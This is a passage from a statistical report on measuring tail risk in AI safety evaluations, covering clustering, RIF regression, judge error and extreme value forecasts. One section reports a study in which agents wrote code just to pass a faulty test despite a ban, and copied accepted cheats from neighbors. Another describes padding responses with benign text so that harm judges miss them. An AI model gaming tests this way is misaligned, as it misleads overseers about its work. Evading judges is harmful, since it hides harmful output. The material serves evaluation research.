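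*From Coverage to Consequences*, the study of Tennessee's cuts to public health insurance, used simulations to compare methods for this situation. A version of the bootstrap widely used in earlier studies of the program greatly overstated statistical significance. Resampling the residuals of whole clusters was too cautious, rejecting a true hypothesis of no effect less than 5 percent of the time. Similarly, resampling the prompts of one treated model cannot show what another training run would have produced.

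The available solutions estimate the missing variation from untreated clusters. Suppose a developer has one model trained with the new method and five trained with the old one, and their 90th percentiles on a large suite have a standard deviation of 0.02 within each method. A t-test with four degrees of freedom would require a difference of at least 2.78 × 0.02 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.061. This test assumes that treated runs vary as much as untreated ones. Ranking the models avoids assuming a normal distribution but requires more runs. If the method has no effect, the treated model has a one-in-20 chance of being the safest of 20, so the developer would need 19 untreated runs to reach the 5 percent level.

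Equal variation is a doubtful assumption for training methods. On one task, the seed-to-seed standard deviation for Qwen-3.5-4B was 0.002 with one defense and 0.118 with another. Econometricians have tried to relax the assumption. The t-test paper restricts how much the variances of treated and untreated clusters may differ, and *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) offers a test that allows them to differ in unknown ways. Neither method can supply the information that additional treated runs would provide.

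Unlike Tennessee, AI developers can repeat the treatment. If the developer in the example split the same six runs into three with each method, instead of five with the old and one with the new, the required difference would fall from 0.061 to 0.045. The developer could also see whether the new method gives less consistent results. Repeated runs may be affordable for fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large model. A developer with only one run of the new method can still report that this particular model improved, without claiming that the method caused the improvement or would produce it again.

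### Agents that copy one another

Clustering by prompt assumes that outputs to different prompts are independent. This can fail when AI agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code could not pass it. Vaid forbade the agents to write code just to satisfy the test and counted those that did so as cheating.

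Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbors. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Differences between networks or problems could explain part of this gap, but in a separate experiment that varied only the record of teammates' work each agent saw, adding one cheat marked as accepted raised the same model's cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent.

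All the agents used models with fixed weights, so this dependence arose during use, not training. Clustering by problem would not account for it properly, because the networks covered only two problems, far too few clusters, and influence can also cross from one problem to another. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not seen one.

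Clustering by whole network is safer, but it reduces thousands of outputs to 12 observations. Vaid compared networks in which an agent's neighbors were also linked to each other with networks whose links were random. Cheating reached 26 percent of agents in the first kind and 34 percent in the second. The published counts imply two networks of each kind, totaling 382 agents per kind. If the agents were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.3 percentage points, and the 8-point gap would be significant. With only two networks of each kind, the gap could easily be due to chance, and Vaid notes that the experiment had little power to detect such a difference.

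Copying also complicates the comparison of treated and untreated outputs. If a developer gives a filter to half the agents in a network, the filter may also make the other half safer by removing bad examples that they would have copied. The difference between the two halves would then understate the benefit of giving the filter to everyone. The developer can avoid this by randomly assigning the filter to whole networks, and by using many small networks instead of a few large ones, as long as the small ones resemble those in real use.

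## Coarse scores, sparse tails and judge error

RIF regression for a quantile divides by the density of scores at that quantile, so the density has to exist. *Unified unconditional regression for multivariate quantiles, M-quantiles and expectiles* (Merlo, Petrella and colleagues, 2023) states the theory for outcomes with an absolutely continuous distribution, in which no single value holds a positive share of the data. Many harm scores violate this condition. For example, the StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used returns only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

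### When scores take five values

Suppose such a judge scores 1,000 outputs.

| Score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 800 | 80 | 65 | 35 | 20 |

The 95th percentile is the 950th score in rising order, which is 0.75 because only 945 outputs score 0.5 or less. If five outputs drop from 0.75 to 0.5, this trivial improvement lowers the percentile by a quarter of the scale, to 0.5. If instead 29 harmless outputs become maximally harmful, the number of worst outputs more than doubles, but the percentile stays at 0.75 because 951 outputs still score 0.75 or less.

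Software will still run the regression, because a kernel density estimate always produces a number. Suppose multi-turn outputs get the maximum score one percentage point more often than single-turn outputs. The RIF coefficient for the 95th percentile is then 0.01 divided by the estimated density at 0.75, and that density depends almost entirely on the bandwidth.

| Bandwidth (Gaussian kernel) | Estimated density at 0.75 | Coefficient |
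|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.036 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.065 |

With continuous scores, a narrower bandwidth and more data would bring the density estimate closer to the true density. With these coarse scores, the density estimate grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks, and the coefficient approaches zero. Zero is the correct rate of change, since a small enough change in the prompt mix leaves the 95th percentile at 0.75, but it doesn't help predict the effect of a larger change. The RIF also no longer averages to the quantile, because 98 percent of outputs score 0.75 or less, not 95 percent. With a bandwidth of 0.05, the average is 0.64 instead of 0.75.

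Adding small random numbers to the scores breaks the ties, but the estimated density then depends on the size of those numbers. If the judge is a language model that exposes its probability for each score, the team can instead use the probability-weighted average, which is much finer-grained. The team can then estimate the density used in the RIF, but the average mixes the judge's uncertainty with the severity of the output.

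A ceiling on scores causes a similar failure. If 8 percent of outputs score 1 before an intervention and 6 percent do afterwards, the 95th percentile stays at 1. No output can score above 1, so every output has the same RIF and the coefficient is exactly zero. Entesari and Fazlyab avoided this problem for Llama-3.1-8B by reporting the median, which doesn't describe the tail.

### Few outputs in the tail

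Continuous scores don't help much if few of them are near the quantile. With 700 prompts and one output for each, only seven scores lie above the 99th percentile. Suppose the 17 highest scores are 0.79, 0.81, 0.82, 0.84, 0.85, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.91, 0.94, 0.96, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99. The 99th percentile is 0.90. Half of the prompts are multi-turn, and they produced five of the seven scores above 0.90, so the exceedance rates for multi-turn and other prompts differ by 3/350, or 0.0086. The simplest kernel gives these coefficients on the multi-turn indicator.

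| Bandwidth | Scores in the window | Estimated density | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.024 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 0.13 | 0.067 |
| 0.08 | 13 | 0.12 | 0.074 |

The coefficient triples across plausible bandwidths. A count of nine has a relative standard error of about a third, so even the steadier estimates near the bottom of the table are rough. A wider window includes more scores but covers most of the tail, where the density may vary.

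The numerator is no more reliable. A fair coin tossed seven times gives a split of five to two or more uneven 45 percent of the time. No choice of bandwidth can fix that, and bootstrapping the whole procedure, as Rios-Avila advises, would show the uncertainty without reducing it. The team needs more prompts or a less extreme quantile.

### Exceedance rates

An exceedance rate requires no density estimate. For a fixed threshold c, it is the mean of the indicator 1{y > c}. The RIF of a mean is the variable itself, so the RIF regression is an ordinary regression of the indicator on the covariates. In Rios-Avila's Stata software, the closest option is the poverty headcount, which is the share of people below a poverty line, so its coefficients have the opposite sign.

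An exceedance rate is a mean, so its share effect also equals the full effect of switching an intervention on, whatever share of outputs is treated.

A team whose policy sets a limit on a quantile can usually restate it as an exceedance rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that keeping a quantile of a loss at or below a limit is equivalent to controlling the mean of an indicator that the loss exceeds the limit. For example, the 95th percentile is at most 0.5 exactly when no more than 5 percent of outputs score above 0.5. In the five-value example, that share falls from 5.5 to 5.0 percent when five outputs improve, which describes the change better than a drop of 0.25 in the percentile.

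The result depends on the threshold. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used a language model to rate whether AI assistants' responses showed an understanding of safety concerns, then applied a threshold to the ratings. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 lowered the measured rate from 62.7 to 56.9 percent on 225 responses, while the human labels gave 66.2 percent. The study chose 3 by comparison with the human labels. A safety team can choose its threshold the same way, provided it does so before comparing its models.

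### Expected shortfall

An exceedance rate gives a score just over the threshold the same weight as a score of 1. Expected shortfall measures severity by averaging the worst share 1 − τ of outputs. Write q for the τ-quantile and (x)₊ for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

ES = q + E[(Y − q)₊] / (1 − τ).

To find its influence function, move a share ε of the weight to a score y, as for the quantile. The quantile may shift, and q′ denotes its rate of change at ε = 0. Differentiating the formula gives

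dES/dε = q′ + {(y − q)₊ − E[(Y − q)₊] − q′(1 − F(q))} / (1 − τ).

The terms with q′ add up to q′[1 − (1 − F(q))/(1 − τ)], which is zero because F(q) = τ. The density enters only through q′, so it drops out. Adding expected shortfall to what remains gives the RIF:

RIF(y; ES) = q + (y − q) · 1{y > q} / (1 − τ).

The formula also works for coarse scores. If ties make F(q) greater than τ, a small enough shift of weight does not move the quantile, so q′ is zero. The exception is when scores are discrete and F(q) equals τ exactly.

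The ten untreated and ten treated scores from the start of the report illustrate the calculation at τ = 0.8, where expected shortfall is the average of the two highest scores in each group.

| Group | 80th percentile | RIF of the eight lowest scores | RIF of the two highest scores | Average RIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.20 and 2.20 | 0.70 |
| Treated | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.35 and 3.05 | 0.82 |

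The averages match the direct calculation, (0.60 + 0.80)/2 = 0.70 and (0.75 + 0.89)/2 = 0.82. The 80th percentile improved by 0.10, but the outputs above it got worse by 0.12 on average.

Standard errors are also simpler for expected shortfall than for the quantile. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the variance of expected shortfall by raising every score below the quantile to the quantile, taking the sample variance, and dividing by (1 − τ)² and the number of prompts. This is the variance of the RIF divided by the sample size. For the quantile, the paper uses the bootstrap because the density is harder to estimate.

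Estimating how switching on an intervention changes expected shortfall still requires a separate RIF for each group. In the earlier example of a very effective intervention, untreated scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and treated scores from 0 to 0.2. Expected shortfall at the 95th percentile falls from 0.975 to 0.195, a change of −0.78, but a pooled regression with equal groups estimates the change as −0.10.

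The next table returns to the five-value judge to compare the three measures.

| Change to the 1,000 outputs | 95th percentile | Share above 0.5 | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 5.5% | 0.85 |
| Five fall from 0.75 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 5.0% | 0.85 |
| 29 rise from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 8.4% | 0.995 |

Expected shortfall misses the small improvement because it happens just outside the worst 50 outputs. Unlike a quantile or an exceedance rate, expected shortfall also assumes that equal differences in score mean equal differences in harm. Chen and colleagues note that machine scores often lack an interpretable scale, and that a toxicity score of 0.85 may be unacceptable at work but acceptable in historical research. With 700 prompts and τ = 0.99, expected shortfall averages only seven scores, so one misjudged output can move it by up to a seventh of the error in that output's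 score. It is most useful alongside an exceedance rate, which shows whether a rise comes from more bad outputs or from worse ones.

Merlo and colleagues extend RIF regression to expectiles, which resemble quantiles but also depend on how far scores lie from the chosen point. Expectiles can show that the top scores have worsened, but they are harder to explain to someone setting a safety limit because no fixed share of outputs lies above them.

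### How noise widens a tail

A tail can look long only because the team measured each prompt imprecisely. Suppose every prompt has the same 0.02 probability of a harmful output, and the team estimates it from ten draws. About 82 percent of prompts produce no harmful outputs, and 98 percent produce at most one. The 95th percentile of the observed averages is therefore 0.10, five times the true value. With 100 draws per prompt, the 95th percentile is still 0.05.

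Using equal numbers of draws for both models does not remove the problem, because the observed percentile can move only in steps of 0.10. If an intervention halves every prompt's risk to 0.01, the observed 95th percentile stays at 0.10, so a true drop of 0.01 appears as no change. If it instead lowers the risk to 0.005, just over 95 percent of prompts produce no harmful outputs, so the observed percentile falls to 0 and a true drop of 0.015 appears as a drop of 0.10.

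A team can check how much of the spread is noise. If p̂ is a prompt's observed rate in m draws, p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1) estimates the sampling variance of that rate. The team can average this estimate over prompts and subtract the result from the variance of the observed rates to estimate the variance of the true risks. In this example, the average sampling variance and the variance of the observed rates are both about 0.002, so the estimated true variance is about zero and the apparent tail is an artifact. The pooled distribution of single outputs doesn't need this correction, because the randomness in those outputs is part of what users experience.

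Random errors by the judge widen the tail of single outputs in the same way. Suppose true scores are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and lie far enough from 0 and 1 that the limits don't matter. A judge that adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 raises the standard deviation of the observed scores to 0.18 and their 95th percentile by about 0.05. If the errors on treated outputs instead have a standard deviation of 0.15, the treated model's 95th percentile appears another 0.05 higher, even if the two models are equally safe. Averaging several judgments of each output reduces these errors, but not errors that the judge repeats every time.

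### Errors that favor one model

For an exceedance rate, the effect of judge error is easy to calculate. Let π be the true share of harmful outputs, s the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and w the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. The judge's measured rate is

r = w + (s − w)π.

Suppose the judge flags a share s of harmful outputs and a share w of harmless ones, and both shares are the same for the two models. The measured difference in harm rates is then (s − w) times the true difference. With s = 0.9 and w = 0.02, the judge understates the difference by 12 percent but gets its direction right. The measured harm rate for each model can still be far off. If 1 percent of a model's outputs are harmful, the judge flags 2.9 percent, and about two-thirds of these are false alarms.

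An intervention can also change the style of outputs, which can affect the judge's errors. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote model responses as bullet points, news or stories while preserving their content. A person's labels for the rewritten responses matched the original labels almost perfectly, but some judges were less consistent. The HarmBench judge, a widely used classifier, missed 36% of harmful responses in a storytelling style, up from 12% in the original style, while its rate of wrong flags fell from 22% to 14%.

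Suppose the untreated model writes in the ordinary style, the treated model writes in the storytelling style, and 10 percent of each model's outputs are harmful. With these error rates, the judge flags 0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.22 = 28.6 percent of untreated outputs and 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.14 = 19.0 percent of treated ones. The measured rate falls by almost ten percentage points although the true rate of harmful outputs is unchanged.

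The error rates are uncertain because Eiras and colleagues used only 100 responses, half of them harmful. The effect of rewriting responses as stories also varied by judge. Llama Guard missed no more harmful responses than before but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Using bullet points instead slightly improved every judge's accuracy. Adding benign text before and after each response had a larger effect, causing WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, to miss every harmful one. The researchers designed this as an attack, but safety training that teaches a model to surround its answers with disclaimers might produce a milder version by accident.

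### Evidence on harm judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the most critical recent study, compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on outputs from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic. False alarms particularly inflated the measured success of Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, because each attempt gives the judge another opportunity to label a harmless output harmful.

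However, people labeled only outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5. Outputs that mislead one judge may well mislead others, so accuracy on this sample is probably lower than on ordinary outputs. The study also can't measure how often StrongREJECT misses harm, because it excluded the outputs that scored lower. A positive result can be unreliable, since people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, or 22 percent (the paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). Angell and colleagues used the same judge, but with a stricter cut-off of 0.75 and no jailbreaks, so its precision in their study may have been quite different.

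Other judges err in the opposite direction. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 14 to 1 and 20 to 1 under two versions of the instructions, and by 5 to 1 when the instructions included examples. Another judge in the study had more false alarms than misses. A change of judge or instructions between two evaluations could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the safety intervention.

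Judges also disagree with each other. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, four automated measures had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Trends averaged over many outputs were still generally consistent, but a tail measure depends on relatively few outputs, so disagreements are less likely to cancel out. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognizing explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

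Some validations are more favorable. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used 80 examples with severity scores from 1 to 5. Two language-model judges gave exactly the same score as a human for 85 percent of reasoning traces and 87 percent of final responses. This was at least as high as the agreement between humans. High agreement can still be misleading when most outputs have the same label. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health conversations, the judge agreed with human labels in 78 to 87 percent of cases, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39.

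A team can't infer from these figures how its own judge will perform on its own treated outputs. To find out, it needs human labels for outputs from both models.

### Correcting scores with human labels

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

π = (r − w) / (s − w).

For the storytelling example, this gives (0.286 − 0.22)/0.66 = 0.10 for the untreated model and (0.19 − 0.14)/0.50 = 0.10 for the treated one, so the false improvement disappears. Applying the untreated error rates to both models would give the treated model a harm rate of −4.5 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction that removes false alarms but not misses. It multiplies the flagged rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful.

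Another method does not require separate estimates of s and w. People label a random sample of each model's outputs, and the team adds the average human label minus the average judge label in that sample to the judge's overall rate. In the next example, a judge scores 7,000 independent outputs from each model and people label 500 of them.

| Quantity | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate in 7,000 outputs | 9.0% | 6.0% |
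| False alarms in 500 labeled outputs | 20 | 5 |
| Misses in 500 labeled outputs | 10 | 15 |
| Correction | −2.0 points | +2.0 points |
| Corrected rate | 7.0% | 8.0% |

The judge's scores show a fall of 3.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. The corrected estimate is a rise of 1.0 point, with a standard error of about 1.5, so the team can't tell whether the intervention helped. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 500 labels, so scoring more outputs with the judge would barely reduce it. If the outputs share prompts, the standard errors must also allow for clustering.

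When harm is rare, most randomly chosen outputs are harmless, and labeling them gives the team little information. The team can instead label every output that the judge scored high and a random 2 percent of the rest, then weight the labels the same way as for partly scored logs. The low-scoring sample is needed to find harmful outputs the judge missed, but each one found counts as 50 and adds a lot of variance.

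If people score severity on the same scale as the judge, the team can correct the exceedance rate at a series of thresholds. The score at which the corrected rate crosses 5 percent is the corrected 95th percentile. Human scores are also noisy, so at least some outputs should have scores from several people.

### Forecasting beyond the data

A suite of 1,000 prompts can't directly show the risk of the worst prompt in 100,000. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to it with extreme value theory. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability p, its chance of producing the behavior, to a score ψ = −log(−log p). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score is close to a straight line:

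log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The method fits a and b by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores. The prompt expected to be the worst of n has S = 1/n, so its score is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, where a is negative. Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast.

On the fitted line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in n. Suppose the line puts the riskiest 1 percent of prompts above p = 0.0001 and the riskiest 0.1 percent above p = 0.001. In natural logarithms, −log p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. The forecast −log p is then 5.18 for the worst of 10,000 prompts, or p = 0.006, and 3.89 for the worst of 100,000, or p = 0.02.

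Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The table compares the results with those of a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts.

| Result | Extreme value method | Log-normal method |
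|---|---|---|
| Average error in the highest risk, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in the chance of at least one target output (1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme value forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. Since 72 percent of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. A smaller test repeatedly sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any output containing a key term, and its average error was only 0.17 powers of ten.

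The forecasts come without uncertainty estimates, and the tests assumed that future prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts. The researchers also acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the suite, because they rely on only ten scores. This is a serious weakness when comparing two models, because an intervention that halves the highest risk changes it by 0.3 powers of ten, much less than the typical error in the main tests. Errors that affect both forecasts alike would cancel, but nobody has shown how often that happens. Zhou's pilot is also a reason for caution, because an apparent change in the tail index nearly vanished with more prompts.

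Angell and colleagues make a related forecast without fitting a curve to the tail. If F(t) is the share of evaluation prompts with a harm probability of t or less, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)^n.

They tested this on their 7,725 reworded requests, using a random 30 percent to forecast the risk in the other 70 percent. The forecasts were close to the observed values at several thresholds. However, a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both parts, so the test shows only that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of requests already in the forecasting data.

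The formula is also sensitive to small counts. Suppose two of 2,317 evaluation prompts exceed t. The formula gives a 58 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will exceed t, but with only two exceedances, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 10 to 96 percent. If no evaluation prompt exceeds t, the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. Extreme value extrapolation can give a positive forecast in that case, but only by assuming that the straight line continues.

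### Upper bounds without a density

Some decisions only require showing that the tail is no worse than a limit. For a single quantile, the highest scores give an upper bound without assuming a shape for the distribution. In the example with 700 prompts, the number of scores above the true 99th percentile has a binomial distribution with a mean of seven. There is a 97 percent chance that at least three scores are above the true percentile, in which case the third-highest score is an upper bound. That score is 0.97, so the team can report 0.97 as the bound with at least 95 percent confidence.

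*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this to many measures at once. Its method finds a curve that lies below the true distribution function F everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of error. A lower bound on F gives an upper bound on every quantile, and averaging these upper bounds over the tail gives an upper bound on expected shortfall. The guarantee holds for any distribution and any finite sample, but it requires independent scores from the population of interest. If the team has several outputs per prompt, it would need to use one output or one summary score for each prompt.

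Covering every quantile at once makes the bounds loose. The one-sided Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a classical choice, lowers the observed curve by √(ln(1/δ)/2n), which is 0.046 for 700 prompts and δ = 0.05. The bound on the 95th percentile is then the score at rank 0.996, which is again the third-highest, 0.97. The bound on the average of the worst 5 percent is 0.999, just below the maximum possible score. Snell and colleagues therefore use statistics that are more precise in the tail.

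Chen and colleagues get tighter bounds by targeting one measure and adding a multiple of its standard error to the estimate. They use this bound and human ratings to choose a cut-off for a machine judge's scores, so that the human-rated tail of the outputs that pass stays within a limit. The method works even if the judge ranks outputs badly, but a worse judge makes the system generate more responses before one passes. They tested it on responses to 10,000 prompts from Llama 2 7B. The "human" ratings came from a toxicity classifier and the "machine" ratings from a deliberately biased version of it, so the tests do not show how the method handles real disagreements between people and machine judges.

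The theorem behind this approach holds only as the sample grows. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the approach with 200 calibration cases. It kept expected shortfall within the limit in only about 84 percent of trials, below the required confidence level. The older bounds held in every trial but were very conservative.

Shi and colleagues' method uses the fact that n sorted calibration scores divide the scale into n + 1 intervals. If new scores are independent draws from the same distribution, every way of allocating them among the intervals is equally likely. The method simulates many allocations, gives each new score the highest value in its interval, and takes a high percentile of the resulting risk. Ties do not invalidate the guarantee. In an image-labeling test, the average gap between the target and actual expected shortfall fell from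 more than 0.32 with the older bounds to 0.08, and the limit held in 96 percent of trials. They tested the method on image and emotion classifiers, not on harm scores.

All these methods bound a level, not a change. With 700 prompts, the 26th-highest score is a 95 percent upper bound on the 95th percentile. For Qwen-3.5-4B, interpolating between the published percentiles gives an upper bound of about 0.86 before safety alignment and 0.90 after. The 0.04 difference between these upper bounds does not bound the increase. To bound the increase, the team must subtract the old model's lower bound, about 0.79, from the new model's upper bound. The 95th percentile therefore rose by at most 0.11, with at least 90 percent confidence. Subtracting the old model's upper bound from the new model's lower bound allows a fall of up to 0.04. This range ignores the pairing of prompts, so a paired bootstrap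 of the difference would usually be more informative.
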